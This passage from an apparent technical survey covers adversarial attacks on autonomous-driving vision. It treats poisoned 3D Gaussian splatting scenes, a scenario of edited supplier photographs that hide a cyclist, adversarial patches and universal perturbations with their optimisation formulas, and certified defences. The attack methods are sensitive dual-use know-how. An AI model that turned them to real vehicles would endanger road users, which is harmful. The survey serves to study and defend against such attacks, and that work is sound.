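3. Adjust the scene for up to 20,000 steps so that it matches the repainted pictures inside the range and the original renderings outside it.
4. From time to time, repaint the current renderings and continue.

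The attacker does the fitting here, so there is no two-level problem of predicting the victim's fit. The whole attack takes about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The original renderings in step 3 are essential because the colour function is smooth, and without them a change made for one direction would spread to neighbouring ones.

The 2026 revision of the paper pools six object detectors and counts how often the attack made them miss or misname an object that they had found in the unaltered scene:

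| Object and disguise | Successes | Lowest and highest for one detector |
|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above, as grass | 65% | 43%, 98% |
| Car seen from above, as road | 51% | 11%, 100% |
| Stop sign from the ground, as a clock | 59% | 48%, 84% |
| Stop sign from the ground, as a football | 40% | 20%, 52% |

Even in unaltered views, the detectors found the overhead car only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the stop sign. The stop sign is also the more relevant case for a car on the road.

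Views outside the chosen angles also change somewhat. In these views, the altered stop-sign scene matches the original at 31.5 dB, while the car scene matches at only 26.1 dB, a typical error of about 13 colour levels. Hull and colleagues say the normal views closely track the source, which seems fair for the sign but a bit generous for the car.

The role of direction-dependent colour is also less certain than the paper suggests. When Hull and colleagues gave each Gaussian one fixed colour, the car-as-grass attack remained about as strong from above. They conclude that a defender can't stop the attack by simplifying the colours, and that direction-dependent colour serves to hide it. But they don't report how the other views looked in that test. A car's roof is mostly out of sight from the ground, so in this case much of the hiding may not depend on direction-dependent colour.

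Hull and colleagues also tried two defences, rebuilding both from the published descriptions because neither had public code. They had not adapted their attack to either one. DefenseSplat recovered 6% of the lost detections overall. DEGauss, which adds protective changes to a scene file so that later edits go wrong, recovered 2.5%. Both made detection worse for the car disguised as grass, and DEGauss reduced it from 25% to almost zero. The best result came from DEGauss, which recovered about half of the lost detections for the stop sign disguised as a football. DefenseSplat's failure on the car is unsurprising because its filter removes only fine changes, and painting a car as grass is a large, coarse change.

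### Poisoned streets in a test library

A carmaker might buy photographs of a junction from a supplier, fit a 3DGS scene to them and add the scene to a library for testing its driving software. None of the studies above poisons such a library or runs a driving system in a poisoned scene, so what follows is an inference from their separate results.

A dishonest supplier who controls only the photographs could use Poison-splat to increase the carmaker's computing bill. Pasting an object into a single photograph would fail, as it did in all seven of Ke and colleagues' scenes. The supplier could instead edit the same object in every photograph, which is much simpler than any of the published attacks and takes careful image editing but no adversarial method. If a cyclist is missing from all of them, the views agree, so fitting will not correct the omission and the reconstructed scene will contain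 an empty road.

An attacker who can write to the finished scene file could use ComplicitSplat's method. If a stop sign stands three metres to the side of the car's path, the car sees it at an angle of 3 degrees from 60 metres away and 17 degrees from 10 metres. The attacker could choose a range of angles that covers the whole approach, and an engineer who inspected the sign from across the street would still see a normal one. An object planted with StealthAttack is less useful here because it is visible from one position and its Gaussians lie at different depths, so it would probably break up within a few frames as the car moved forward.

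An attacker gains more from an edit that makes a simulated test easier than from one that makes it harder. If a stop sign is disguised as a clock and the driving system runs past it, the system fails the test, and engineers who review the recording will see a clock on a pole. This wastes their time but hardly endangers anyone. If the edit removes a cyclist, the system passes, and the engineers have no reason to review the recording.

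The carmaker can detect tampering with the scene file by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, or by rendering the scene from the original camera positions and comparing the results with the photographs. Neither check helps if the supplier edited the photographs, because the scene will match the edited versions. To detect those edits, the carmaker needs pictures of the same junction from a second source, taken close enough in time to the supplier's that a cyclist missing from one set suggests editing rather than a change in traffic.

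## Proofs that a segmentation cannot be changed

Several segmentation networks looked robust until someone ran a stronger attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change to the image within a stated size can alter a pixel's label, whatever the attacker's method or knowledge of the network.

The direct way to prove that a segmentation cannot be changed is to work out what every layer could output for every possible altered image, which takes far too much computation for a driving network. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that even the best-known verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. The usual alternative is randomized smoothing, which works with a network of any size or design.

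### Deriving the certified radius

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and keeps the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image before that label can change. Colours run from 0 to 1, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With two possible labels, the argument runs:

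1. Let $p$ be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy of the clean image "road". The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the clean image.
2. The attacker changes the image by $\delta$. The cloud moves by the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$ and keeps its shape.
3. The proof uses nothing about the network except $p$, so it assumes the worst network that fits. This network answers "road" exactly where the move thins the cloud most, which is everywhere behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.
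4. In any one direction the cloud is a bell curve of width σ. For a share $p$ of it to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the clean image.
5. After the move, the boundary is only $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|$ ahead of the cloud's centre, so "road" keeps a share of $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\right)$.
6. This share stays above one half, and "road" stays the most common label, as long as

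$$\|\delta\|<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.32. After a change of length 0.2, at least 68% of the noisy copies would still yield "road". Cohen and colleagues also proved that no one can derive a larger radius from $p$ alone.

### How small a radius of 0.32 is

A colour frame of 1024 by 2048 pixels has 6.3 million values, and a small change to each of them adds up:

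| Change to the frame | Euclidean length | Within 0.32? |
|---|---|---|
| One value by 80 levels out of 255 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 100 values by 8 levels | 0.31 | Yes |
| One value from black to white | 1.0 | No |
| Every value by a quarter of a level | 2.5 | No |
| Every value by one level | 9.8 | No |
| Every value by 8 levels | 78.7 | No |

A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the frame, alters each colour value by about a thirtieth of a level. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even the smallest attacks on street scenes, which ruined an ordinary network with changes of up to a quarter of a level. The smoothed network may well withstand changes larger than 0.32, but nobody has proved it.

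More noise gives a larger radius, and Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images stay recognisable under stronger noise. But covering a one-level change in every pixel with $p$ = 0.9 would require a σ of 7.7, nearly eight times the range from black to white.

### One test per pixel

Randomized smoothing is hard to extend to 2.1 million labels per frame. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, explain why two obvious approaches fail. If the whole mask counts as one label, the noise nearly always changes some pixel's label, so no single mask wins a majority. If each pixel gets its own certified radius and the frame gets the smallest, one uncertain pixel at the edge of a kerb leaves the whole frame with little or no guarantee.

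Their method, SegCertify, uses one threshold τ for all pixels and leaves the uncertain ones blank:

1. Run the network on a few noisy copies and note each pixel's most common label.
2. Run it on $n$ new copies and count how often each pixel gets that label. New copies are necessary because using the same ones to choose and test a label would bias the test.
3. For each pixel, test whether the label's true probability exceeds τ.
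4. Tighten the tests to allow for their number.
5. Keep the labels that pass and abstain on the other pixels.

Every label that passes has the same certified radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

Step 4 matters because SegCertify guarantees, with 99.9% probability, that no pixel in the frame passes by chance. A single pixel tested at that level passes if 89 of 100 copies agree, but over 2.1 million pixels, such tests could wrongly pass hundreds. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error of 0.001 by the number of pixels, so a pixel needs 98 agreeing copies. Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's correction, which starts with the pixels whose copies agree most and divides the error by the number still to be tested. Once four-fifths of the pixels have passed, 97 agreeing copies are enough.

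A higher threshold needs more copies. At τ = 0.95, a pixel fails even if all 100 copies agree, so Fischer and colleagues used 500. Their results on 100 Cityscapes images include:

| Network | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Pixels left blank | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 97% | 81 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Trained on noisy images | none | 91% | 57 | 0% | 0.5 |
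| SegCertify, full size, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 59 | 11% | 93 |
| SegCertify, half size, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 86% | 54 | 10% | 76 |
| SegCertify, quarter size, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 77% | 38 | 20% | 230 |

Most of the loss comes from training on noise, which lowers the mIoU from 81 to 57 before any certification. The training is still needed because certified accuracy falls sharply without it, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows for image classifiers. Shrinking the image first helps against strong noise. At full size with σ = 0.5, accuracy was only 34%.

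The blank pixels mostly lie where two classes meet. This hardly matters on a large stretch of road, but a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide is nearly all edge, so the certificate is probably weakest for the objects for which it matters most. Certification also takes 93 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 1.3 km.

The proof of Fischer and colleagues' theorem shows only that a pixel's most common label stays the same under attack, though the theorem reads as if SegCertify's output does too. The label's probability can fall from above τ to just above one half, and SegCertify would then leave the pixel blank. An attacker who can't get a pedestrian labeled as road might still be able to make SegCertify leave the pedestrian's pixels blank.

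Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, reduce blanks by falling back on broader classes. If the two leading labels are close in a first set of noisy copies, the method tests a parent class instead, such as "vehicle" for a pixel that switches between car and truck, or "human" for one that switches between rider and person. They report fewer blanks than SegCertify on Cityscapes. The label "human" is almost as useful to a planner as the narrower class, but the method can't do much for a pixel that switches between pedestrian and road, which have no useful shared parent.

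### Certificates in a tenth of a second

Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by constraining each layer so that the network's scores can't change by more than $L$ times the length of the change to the image. If a pixel's top score exceeds the second by a margin $m$, no change shorter than $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can alter its label. With $L = 1$ and $m = 0.3$, this limit is 0.21. One run of the network is enough to compute it for every pixel.

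The attacker also has to share one budget among all the pixels. Changing the label of a pixel with radius $r$ uses up at least $r^2$ of a total of $\varepsilon^2$. At ε = 0.1 the total is 0.01, enough for one pixel with a radius of 0.1 or for 10,000 pixels with a radius of 0.001. Adding pixels from the least robust upwards until the budget runs out gives an upper limit on how many labels any attack can change. On Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels:

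| Length of change | Method | Network runs | Certified pixel accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Built-in limit | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 |
| 0.17 | Built-in limit | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 |

This is about 600 times faster, which makes it conceivable for the first time to certify live camera frames. Massena and colleagues call the certificates comparable, which is fair at 0.10 but less so at 0.17, where SegCertify leads by 7.5 points.

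A certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. On photographs of pets, Massena and colleagues found that the two bounds were close for small changes to the image and further apart for larger ones.

Errors on small objects barely change pixel accuracy, but the same calculation can be restricted to one class. Massena and colleagues did this for polyps in colonoscopy images. At ε = 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels. They give no such figure for pedestrians, which would be more useful to a carmaker.

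At the other extreme, an older method, LocalizedLP, needs 153,600 noisy copies and 20 minutes per image, according to Massena and colleagues. It improves on SegCertify by using the fact that distant parts of an image have little effect on a pixel's label. Work in 2026 has tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 photographs by Cohen and colleagues' method at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and trains a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling. But *RRISE*, like the Laplace-bridged method, deals with image classifiers, and no 2026 result seems to improve on these figures for street scenes.

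### Certificates against patches

None of these radii covers a sticker, which changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. A patch certificate limits the area that the attacker may alter and allows any change within it. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, introduced the first ones for segmentation. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, can restore the correct labels as follows:

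1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the largest patch to be covered.
2. Make five copies. The first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each hides the rest.
3. Fill in the hidden parts of each copy with an inpainting network, which guesses missing image content from what is visible.
4. Segment all five copies and let them vote on each pixel's label.
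5. Certify the pixels on which all five agree.

A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one copy. The patch can therefore corrupt at most two votes, and the other three still form a majority.

A second version only detects attacks. It keeps the network's normal output and compares it with copies in which a single hidden strip moves across the image. At least one strip covers the whole patch, so if the patch has changed a label, that copy should disagree and trigger an alert. The results on ADE20K, where the ordinary network has an mIoU of 53.1, were:

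| | Restoring labels | Detecting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest patch, share of the image | 0.5% | 1% |
| mIoU without an attack | 24.9 | 53.1 |
| Pixels certified and correct | 46% | 64% |
| Certified share of each class, large classes only | 41% | 57% |
| Certified share of each class, all classes | 13% | 33% |
| False alerts on correct pixels | – | 20% |

Restoring labels halves the mIoU even without an attack, because the network works mostly from guessed image content. Detection does not change the output, but it raises an alert on a fifth of the correct pixels in clean images, which is too many for a car to brake in response to each one. Certifying the 2,000 test images took five graphics processors 1.2 hours for restoration and 2 hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 processor-seconds per image. Yatsura and colleagues tested only on ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, both sets of varied photographs,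 so they report no figures for street scenes.

The detection guarantee also holds only for pixels that would have passed the check on the clean image, and a car facing a patch has no clean image to check. *MRCert* (2026), which aims at patch certificates for use after deployment, also states that detection by masking gives no guarantee in this situation. Restoration avoids this problem because a certificate computed from the attacked frame covers every frame that differs from it by a single patch, including the clean frame if the attack used only one patch.

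The limit on patch size is a problem on the road because a poster looks bigger as the car approaches. In a 1024 by 2048 frame, a limit of 0.5% of the image allows a square patch about 102 pixels wide. A poster that is 50 pixels wide at 40 metres is 100 pixels wide at 20 metres, just inside the limit, and 200 pixels wide at 10 metres, where the certificate no longer applies. A patch that completely covers a pedestrian defeats any such method, because no part of the pedestrian is left visible to recover the label from.

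### No certificates for reconstruction or depth

There seems to be no published certificate that bounds how much altered photographs can distort a NeRF, a 3DGS scene or a depth estimate. The nearest work, *Abstract Rendering* (2025), aims to compute everything that can be seen in a Gaussian scene. It covers rendering, but a certificate against poisoned photographs would also have to cover fitting the scene to the photographs.

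Depth looks like the easiest gap to fill. Anani and colleagues mention versions of smoothing for networks that output numbers, including one that takes the median of the outputs on noisy copies. By the same argument as for labels, with σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.17 can't push this median outside the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the unattacked image. Suppose the network places a van nearer than 18 metres in a quarter of those copies and beyond 23 metres in another quarter. The median distance under attack then stays between 18 and 23 metres. A planner could use this range directly, although it would hold only for changes as tiny as those covered in segmentation.

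Smoothing a scene fitted to photographs would take much more computation, because every noisy copy needs its own fit. Each fit took 51 minutes in Kerbl and colleagues' tests of 3DGS, so 100 fits would take three and a half days.

### What a fixed label leaves open about driving safety

A certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If the network labels a pedestrian as road in every noisy copy of an image, smoothing will certify "road". Researchers can find such errors in Cityscapes by comparing the network's output with the hand-made labels, but a car has no such labels for the street ahead.

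Each certificate also covers only one frame. A good average on 100 recorded images suggests how often certification will succeed on similar streets, but it guarantees nothing about the next image. Certifying live frames would help, but the small error that SegCertify permits would add up. At 26 masks per second, an error rate of 0.001 per frame allows a wrongly certified pixel about every 38 seconds. One wrong pixel in two million is harmless in itself, but it means that the proof holds only with high probability.

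*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) discusses the gap between a certified model and a secure system. In driving, that gap includes every step after the segmentation mask is produced. For example, the planner must handle the 11% of pixels that SegCertify leaves unlabelled. The car may hit a pedestrian whose outline is missing if the planner treats those pixels as free space, and it may brake for the edge of every kerb if the planner treats them as obstacles.

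## Universal patterns and printed patches against segmentation

An attacker has no time to recompute a perturbation for every camera frame from a moving car, so they need a single pattern that works on streets they have never seen. Researchers have studied universal perturbations, which are faint and cover the whole image, and adversarial patches, which are plainly visible and cover only part of it. Only a patch can go on a billboard, but patches have so far degraded segmentation much less than universal perturbations have.

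### One faint pattern for every street

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) extended universal perturbations from image classification to segmentation in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. It wasn't obvious that this would work. A segmentation network labels each pixel using a wide area around it, and these areas overlap, so the attacker can't tune the pattern for one label without disturbing others.

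Their method is projected gradient descent towards a chosen wrong mask, with the gradient averaged over $m$ training images:

$$\Xi_{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\left(\Xi_t-\eta\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x_k+\Xi_t,\,y_k)\right)\right)$$

Here $\Xi$ is the shared pattern, $x_k$ is a training image and $y_k$ is the wrong mask that the attacker wants for it. In the first test, every image had the same target, the mask of one arbitrary street. The network was FCN-8s, an early design. With ε = 10/255, its output for unseen Cityscapes images matched the target mask on 91% of pixels. With ε = 2/255, it matched on 61%. Some of this agreement would exist without any attack, because street scenes resemble one another, with road at the bottom and sky at the top.

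The second test aimed to erase only the pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues took the network's own mask of each image and gave every pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest other object. Pedestrians fill so little of a street scene that the loss has to weight their pixels heavily. On unseen images at ε = 10/255, the results were:

| Weight on pedestrian pixels | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels unchanged |
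|---|---|---|
| Same as other pixels | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

In the last row, about one background pixel in seven also changes its label, and Metzen and colleagues concede that a person looking closely would probably become suspicious. The score is also measured in pixels, so the remaining 8% could be scattered specks or a few whole pedestrians, and a planner would react very differently to the two.

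The pattern for hiding pedestrians also worked without adjustment on CamVid, another set of driving images, where it hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and left 80% of the background unchanged. Transferring a pattern to another network was harder. The fixed-mask pattern lowered PSPNet's intersection over union on Cityscapes from 75.8% to 8.8%, but PSPNet's output overlapped with the intended mask by only 9.5%. The attacker could therefore ruin PSPNet's output but not choose what it showed. Consistent with this, the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) observes that patterns computed for different segmentation networks look different.

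Bär and colleagues tested a method, Fast Feature Fool, that needs the network's weights but no street images at all. It looks for a pattern $r$ that excites every layer $\ell$ of the network as strongly as possible when the pattern is the only input, by minimising

$$L(r)=-\log\prod_\ell\|f_\ell(r)\|_2$$

where $f_\ell(r)$ is the output of layer $\ell$. With the pattern added at ε = 10/255, ICNet lost the cars and pedestrians in all four example scenes that they show.

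Both attacks still require control over the numbers that reach the network, so Metzen and colleagues did not claim a physical attack.

### Optimising a patch for a moving camera

With a patch, the attacker can instead use any colours, but only inside a small rectangle. A pattern computed for one view of that rectangle usually fails when the distance, angle or light changes.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with this by optimising the average result over many simulated views. Write $x\oplus t(\delta)$ for street image $x$ with the patch $\delta$ pasted in after a random transformation $t$, such as a change of size, angle or brightness. The attacker looks for

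$$\delta^*=\arg\max_\delta\ \mathbb E_{x,\,t}\left[L\big(f(x\oplus t(\delta)),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $f$ is the network and $y$ the correct mask. In each round, the software pastes transformed copies of the patch into many images, averages the gradients with respect to its colours, and adjusts the colours. Suppose one feature of the patch raises the loss by 5 at one distance and lowers it by 4 at another, while a second feature raises it by 2 at both. The averages are 0.5 and 2, so the optimisation favours the second feature, although the first is stronger in its best view.

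*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) applied EOT to segmentation networks. Its loss counts only pixels outside the patch, so that the attack causes errors beyond the patch itself. Like SegPGD, the attack begins with the pixels that the network still labels correctly and gradually shifts weight to the others. Against ICNet, it converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while an attack using plain cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours.

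The patch must also survive printing. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary material for the paper “Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation”*, describe two additional loss terms for this. The first multiplies together the distances between a patch pixel's colour $p$ and every colour $c$ that the printer can produce:

$$\prod_{c}\|p-c\|$$

The product is zero if the pixel matches any printable colour. The second term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because printers and cameras blur fine noise. Nesti and colleagues found that smoothness was crucial but the printability term wasn't strictly needed. They set that term's weight to zero in their main experiments, so the optimisation made their patches smooth but didn't limit them to printable colours.

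### Damage under the patch and away from it

Any poster hides part of the street, so even a patch of random colours lowers the score. Nesti and colleagues used random patches as the baseline, and their scores appear to include the pixels under the patch. The follow-up, by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, counts only the pixels outside it. Both studies pasted patches into the 500 Cityscapes validation images. For the largest patch, 300 by 600 pixels or 8.6% of the frame, the mIoU was:

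| Network | No patch | Random patch, whole image | Optimised patch, whole image | Random patch, outside it | Optimised patch, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 60 | 38 | 75 | 43 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 54 | 19 | 65 | 22 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 65 | 45 | 76 | 53 |

A random patch lowers ICNet's score by 18 points, but only 3 of those points come from pixels outside the patch. The optimised patch lowers the score outside it by another 32 points, so the attack corrupts the labels of pixels it doesn't cover. The two papers optimised their patches separately, so differences between the whole-image and outside columns are approximate. Smaller patches have less effect. One that covers 2.1% of the frame lowers DDRNet's score outside the patch only from 77 to 70.

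The masks show that the damage stays mostly near the patch in ICNet and DDRNet but spreads over the whole image in PSPNet. The largest patch lowers PSPNet's whole-image score from 67 to 1. The damage may spread because PSPNet pools information from the entire image before it labels a pixel. PSPNet is too slow for real-time use, so the three faster networks are more relevant to a car.

Splitting the same area between two patches usually made the attack stronger. ICNet's score outside the patches fell to 21 and DDRNet's to 35. At the two smaller sizes, though, one patch harmed BiSeNet more than two did.

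These patches are large compared with anything a car's camera normally records. A two-metre-wide poster facing the car must be 3.4 metres away to span 600 pixels in a frame 2,048 pixels wide, assuming a camera with a 90-degree field of view. A 7.5-metre-wide billboard must be 12.8 metres away, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in under a second.

### Billboards in a simulator and a poster outdoors

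Nesti and colleagues then moved to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and put three billboards of 3.75 by 7.5 metres near its roads. The simulator provides the exact position of the camera and the billboard, so their "scene-specific" attack could warp the patch correctly for each training image instead of using random transformations. They placed the finished patch on the billboard and let the simulator render it. The mIoU, averaged here over the three billboards, was:

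| Network | Random patch | Patch optimised in one fixed position | EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 59.3 | 59.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| BiSeNet | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 44.7 |
| DDRNet | 59.3 | 59.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

Patches optimised without transformations were the strongest on Cityscapes, where the largest lowered DDRNet's score to 9, but they had almost no effect on a simulated billboard. A patch that works only in the exact position it was optimised for is therefore no evidence of danger on the road.

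By mIoU, the scene-specific attack beats EOT in four of the nine combinations of network and billboard, ties in four and loses in one, although Nesti and colleagues write that it wins in almost every combination. It has a clear advantage in a few cases, notably for BiSeNet at the first billboard, where it lowered the score from 44 to 31, while EOT lowered it to 36.

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues photographed 1,000 street scenes from a car's dashboard, optimised a patch against ICNet and printed it as a poster of one by two metres. They had no hand-made labels for the photographs, so they treated ICNet's output on the original pictures as correct. The printed patch altered a sizeable area of the mask around it, while a random poster did not. Parts of the mask farther from the patch stayed correct, and the effect weakened as the patch moved away from the camera. They present the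 test as an illustration, with pictures instead of scores. They had trouble finding a quiet corner where the network worked well, a large and sharp print is expensive, and the weather kept changing.

| Setting | Size of patch | Networks | Further loss compared with a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into Cityscapes photographs, EOT | 2.1% to 8.6% of the frame | ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet | 8 to 35 points |
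| On a billboard in CARLA, scene-specific | 3.75 by 7.5 metres | ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet | 2 to 13 points |
| Printed and photographed outdoors | 1 by 2 metres | ICNet | Not measured; visible near the poster |

Nesti and colleagues conclude that these networks are fairly robust to physical patches, and they question whether such attacks matter in practice. The trend supports them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving from digital to physical attacks. The size of the patch in the image changes from row to row, and they had to retrain the networks on simulated images before using CARLA. The outdoor test used one patch design and the network that had looked most robust on Cityscapes. PSPNet, whose performance collapsed in the digital test, was not tested in CARLA or outdoors.

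Segmentation errors can matter even when they are confined to the area around a poster. In the simulator, parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's mask when the billboard was close, which Nesti and colleagues call a possible safety threat. *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, by Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, has since extended this work to natural corruptions that affect part of an image.

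### Hiding pedestrians with a patch

The attacks so far only maximise error. Rossolini and colleagues also tried to make one class disappear while leaving the other labels alone, using two patches with the same total area as the largest single one. They computed new patches for each image and tested them on that same image. The intersection over union of the attacked class, averaged over 100 attacks, changed as follows:

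| Attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road labelled as pavement | 96 → 81 | 96 → 7 | 97 → 0 |
| Pedestrians labelled as their surroundings | 48 → 19 | 56 → 30 | 65 → 26 |
| Cars labelled as their surroundings | 86 → 45 | 86 → 44 | 90 → 30 |

Patches can make two of the networks miss the whole road. Pedestrians and cars are harder to remove, even with a patch made for a single image. Rossolini and colleagues argue that an attack that falls short on one image cannot work on a whole set. Metzen and colleagues hid nearly all pedestrian pixels in unseen images, but they attacked a different, older network, and their pattern covered the whole image, including the pedestrians. A patch has to change the pedestrians' labels from elsewhere in the image.

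### Does a patch work on a network it was not made for?

A roadside attacker probably doesn't have the weights of the network in a passing car, so the patch has to transfer from another network.

Nesti and colleagues optimised patches of 200 by 400 pixels for each of four networks and tested them on all four, using Cityscapes. BiSeNet scored 61 with a random patch, 29 with its own optimised patch and 54 to 58 with patches made for the other networks. Their conclusion that patches lose their effect when transferred is mostly right, but DDRNet is an exception. Its score fell from 71 to 62 with the patches made for ICNet and BiSeNet, and to 59 with its own. On the simulated billboards, however, patches made for other networks had almost no effect.

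Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the experiment with newer networks, including SegFormer, which is a transformer. Each patch measured 200 by 200 pixels and sat in the centre of the image. The mIoU on Cityscapes was:

| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Most harmful patch from another network |
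|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 79.1 | 89.8 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 73.2 | 86.1 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5 | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| ICNet | 65.6 | 62.0 | 65.4 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4 | 29.9 | 68.4 |
| SegFormer | 81.2 | 44.9 | 81.0 |

No patch made for one network lowered another's score by more than a quarter of a point, even among the three PIDNets, which differ mainly in size. SegFormer lost 36 points to its own patch, which covers only 1.9% of the frame. In the example masks, SegFormer's errors extend far from the patch, while those of the other networks stay close to it. Shekhar and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which lets each part of an image influence every other part in a transformer.

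They tested the patches only digitally, and in one respect the training was less realistic than Nesti and colleagues'. The training scales, crops and flips the street image but always pastes the patch at the same size and position and in its original colours, whereas a printed patch looks larger as the car approaches. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SegFormer's weakness would persist outdoors, or whether patches trained under more varied conditions would transfer better.

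Faint perturbations over the whole image transfer much better. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, suggest that ordinary attacks transfer poorly because networks use context to correct local errors and because the perturbation relies too heavily on features of the one network it was computed on. SegTrans therefore divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle from each and blacks out the rest. It computes gradients on five masked copies per round, so the perturbation can't depend on the complete scene.

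With ε = 8/255, a SegTrans perturbation computed on an FCN lowered DeepLabV3+'s score on Cityscapes from 64.1 to 3.5. Ordinary projected gradient descent lowered it to 19.8, and EBAD, an attack that combines several surrogate networks, lowered it to 10.3. Part of SegTrans's advantage comes from making larger changes within the same ε limit. Its images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30.6 dB, or a typical change of 7.5 colour levels, against about 3.2 for ordinary projected gradient descent.

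Song and colleagues write that the choice of surrogate matters little, but their results show a strong effect of the backbone. They attacked three versions of PSPNet with perturbations from an FCN that uses the ResNet-101 backbone:

| PSPNet's backbone | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 56.9 | 23.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 61.4 | 1.7 |

A carmaker that builds on a public backbone may therefore give attackers a useful surrogate even if it keeps its own weights secret. SegTrans, however, alters digital images and computes a separate perturbation for each, so it doesn't produce a roadside poster that works on unknown cars.

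### Cleaning the image and detecting the patch

Defenders can try to clean the image before it reaches the network. Bär and colleagues tested two ways to do this against the universal pattern and against perturbations that removed pedestrians or cars from individual images. Non-local means replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels whose surroundings look similar. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of one million clean tiles, each 5 by 5 pixels. Non-local means worked better against the universal pattern, and quilting worked better against the image-specific perturbations. Combining them worked best in both cases, though it didn't fully restore the masks.

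Neither test involved a patch or an attacker who had planned for the cleaning. Bär and colleagues note that other researchers have defeated similar defences by approximating the gradients the filters were meant to block. Another option is to change the network, and *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* mentions a form of adversarial training designed to protect segmentation from universal patterns.

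Masking, which the certified patch defences rely on, detects patches well, but Rossolini and colleagues note that it is usually too slow for driving.

Their own detector looks for unusually strong signals inside the network instead. To change labels at a distance, a patch tends to drive some internal values far above their normal range. The detector works on one layer:

1. At each position in the layer, take the largest absolute value over all channels.
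2. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, both measured beforehand on clean images.
3. Keep only the values above a threshold, also set on clean images.
4. Add them up, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a second threshold.

Suppose the largest value at some position is normally 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a patch pushes it to 6.0. The normalised value is 8, well above a threshold of, say, 3. Normalising values this way adds little computation to the network's normal run. Rossolini and colleagues report that the method detects patches about as well as HyperNeuron, the earlier method it builds on, with much less delay. They set the second threshold using both clean and patched images, so the method's accuracy may depend on how closely a new patch resembles those examples.

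The detector flags the whole frame without marking which labels are wrong. A car could respond by relying more on lidar until it passes the poster, but it would have to do the same after every false alarm.

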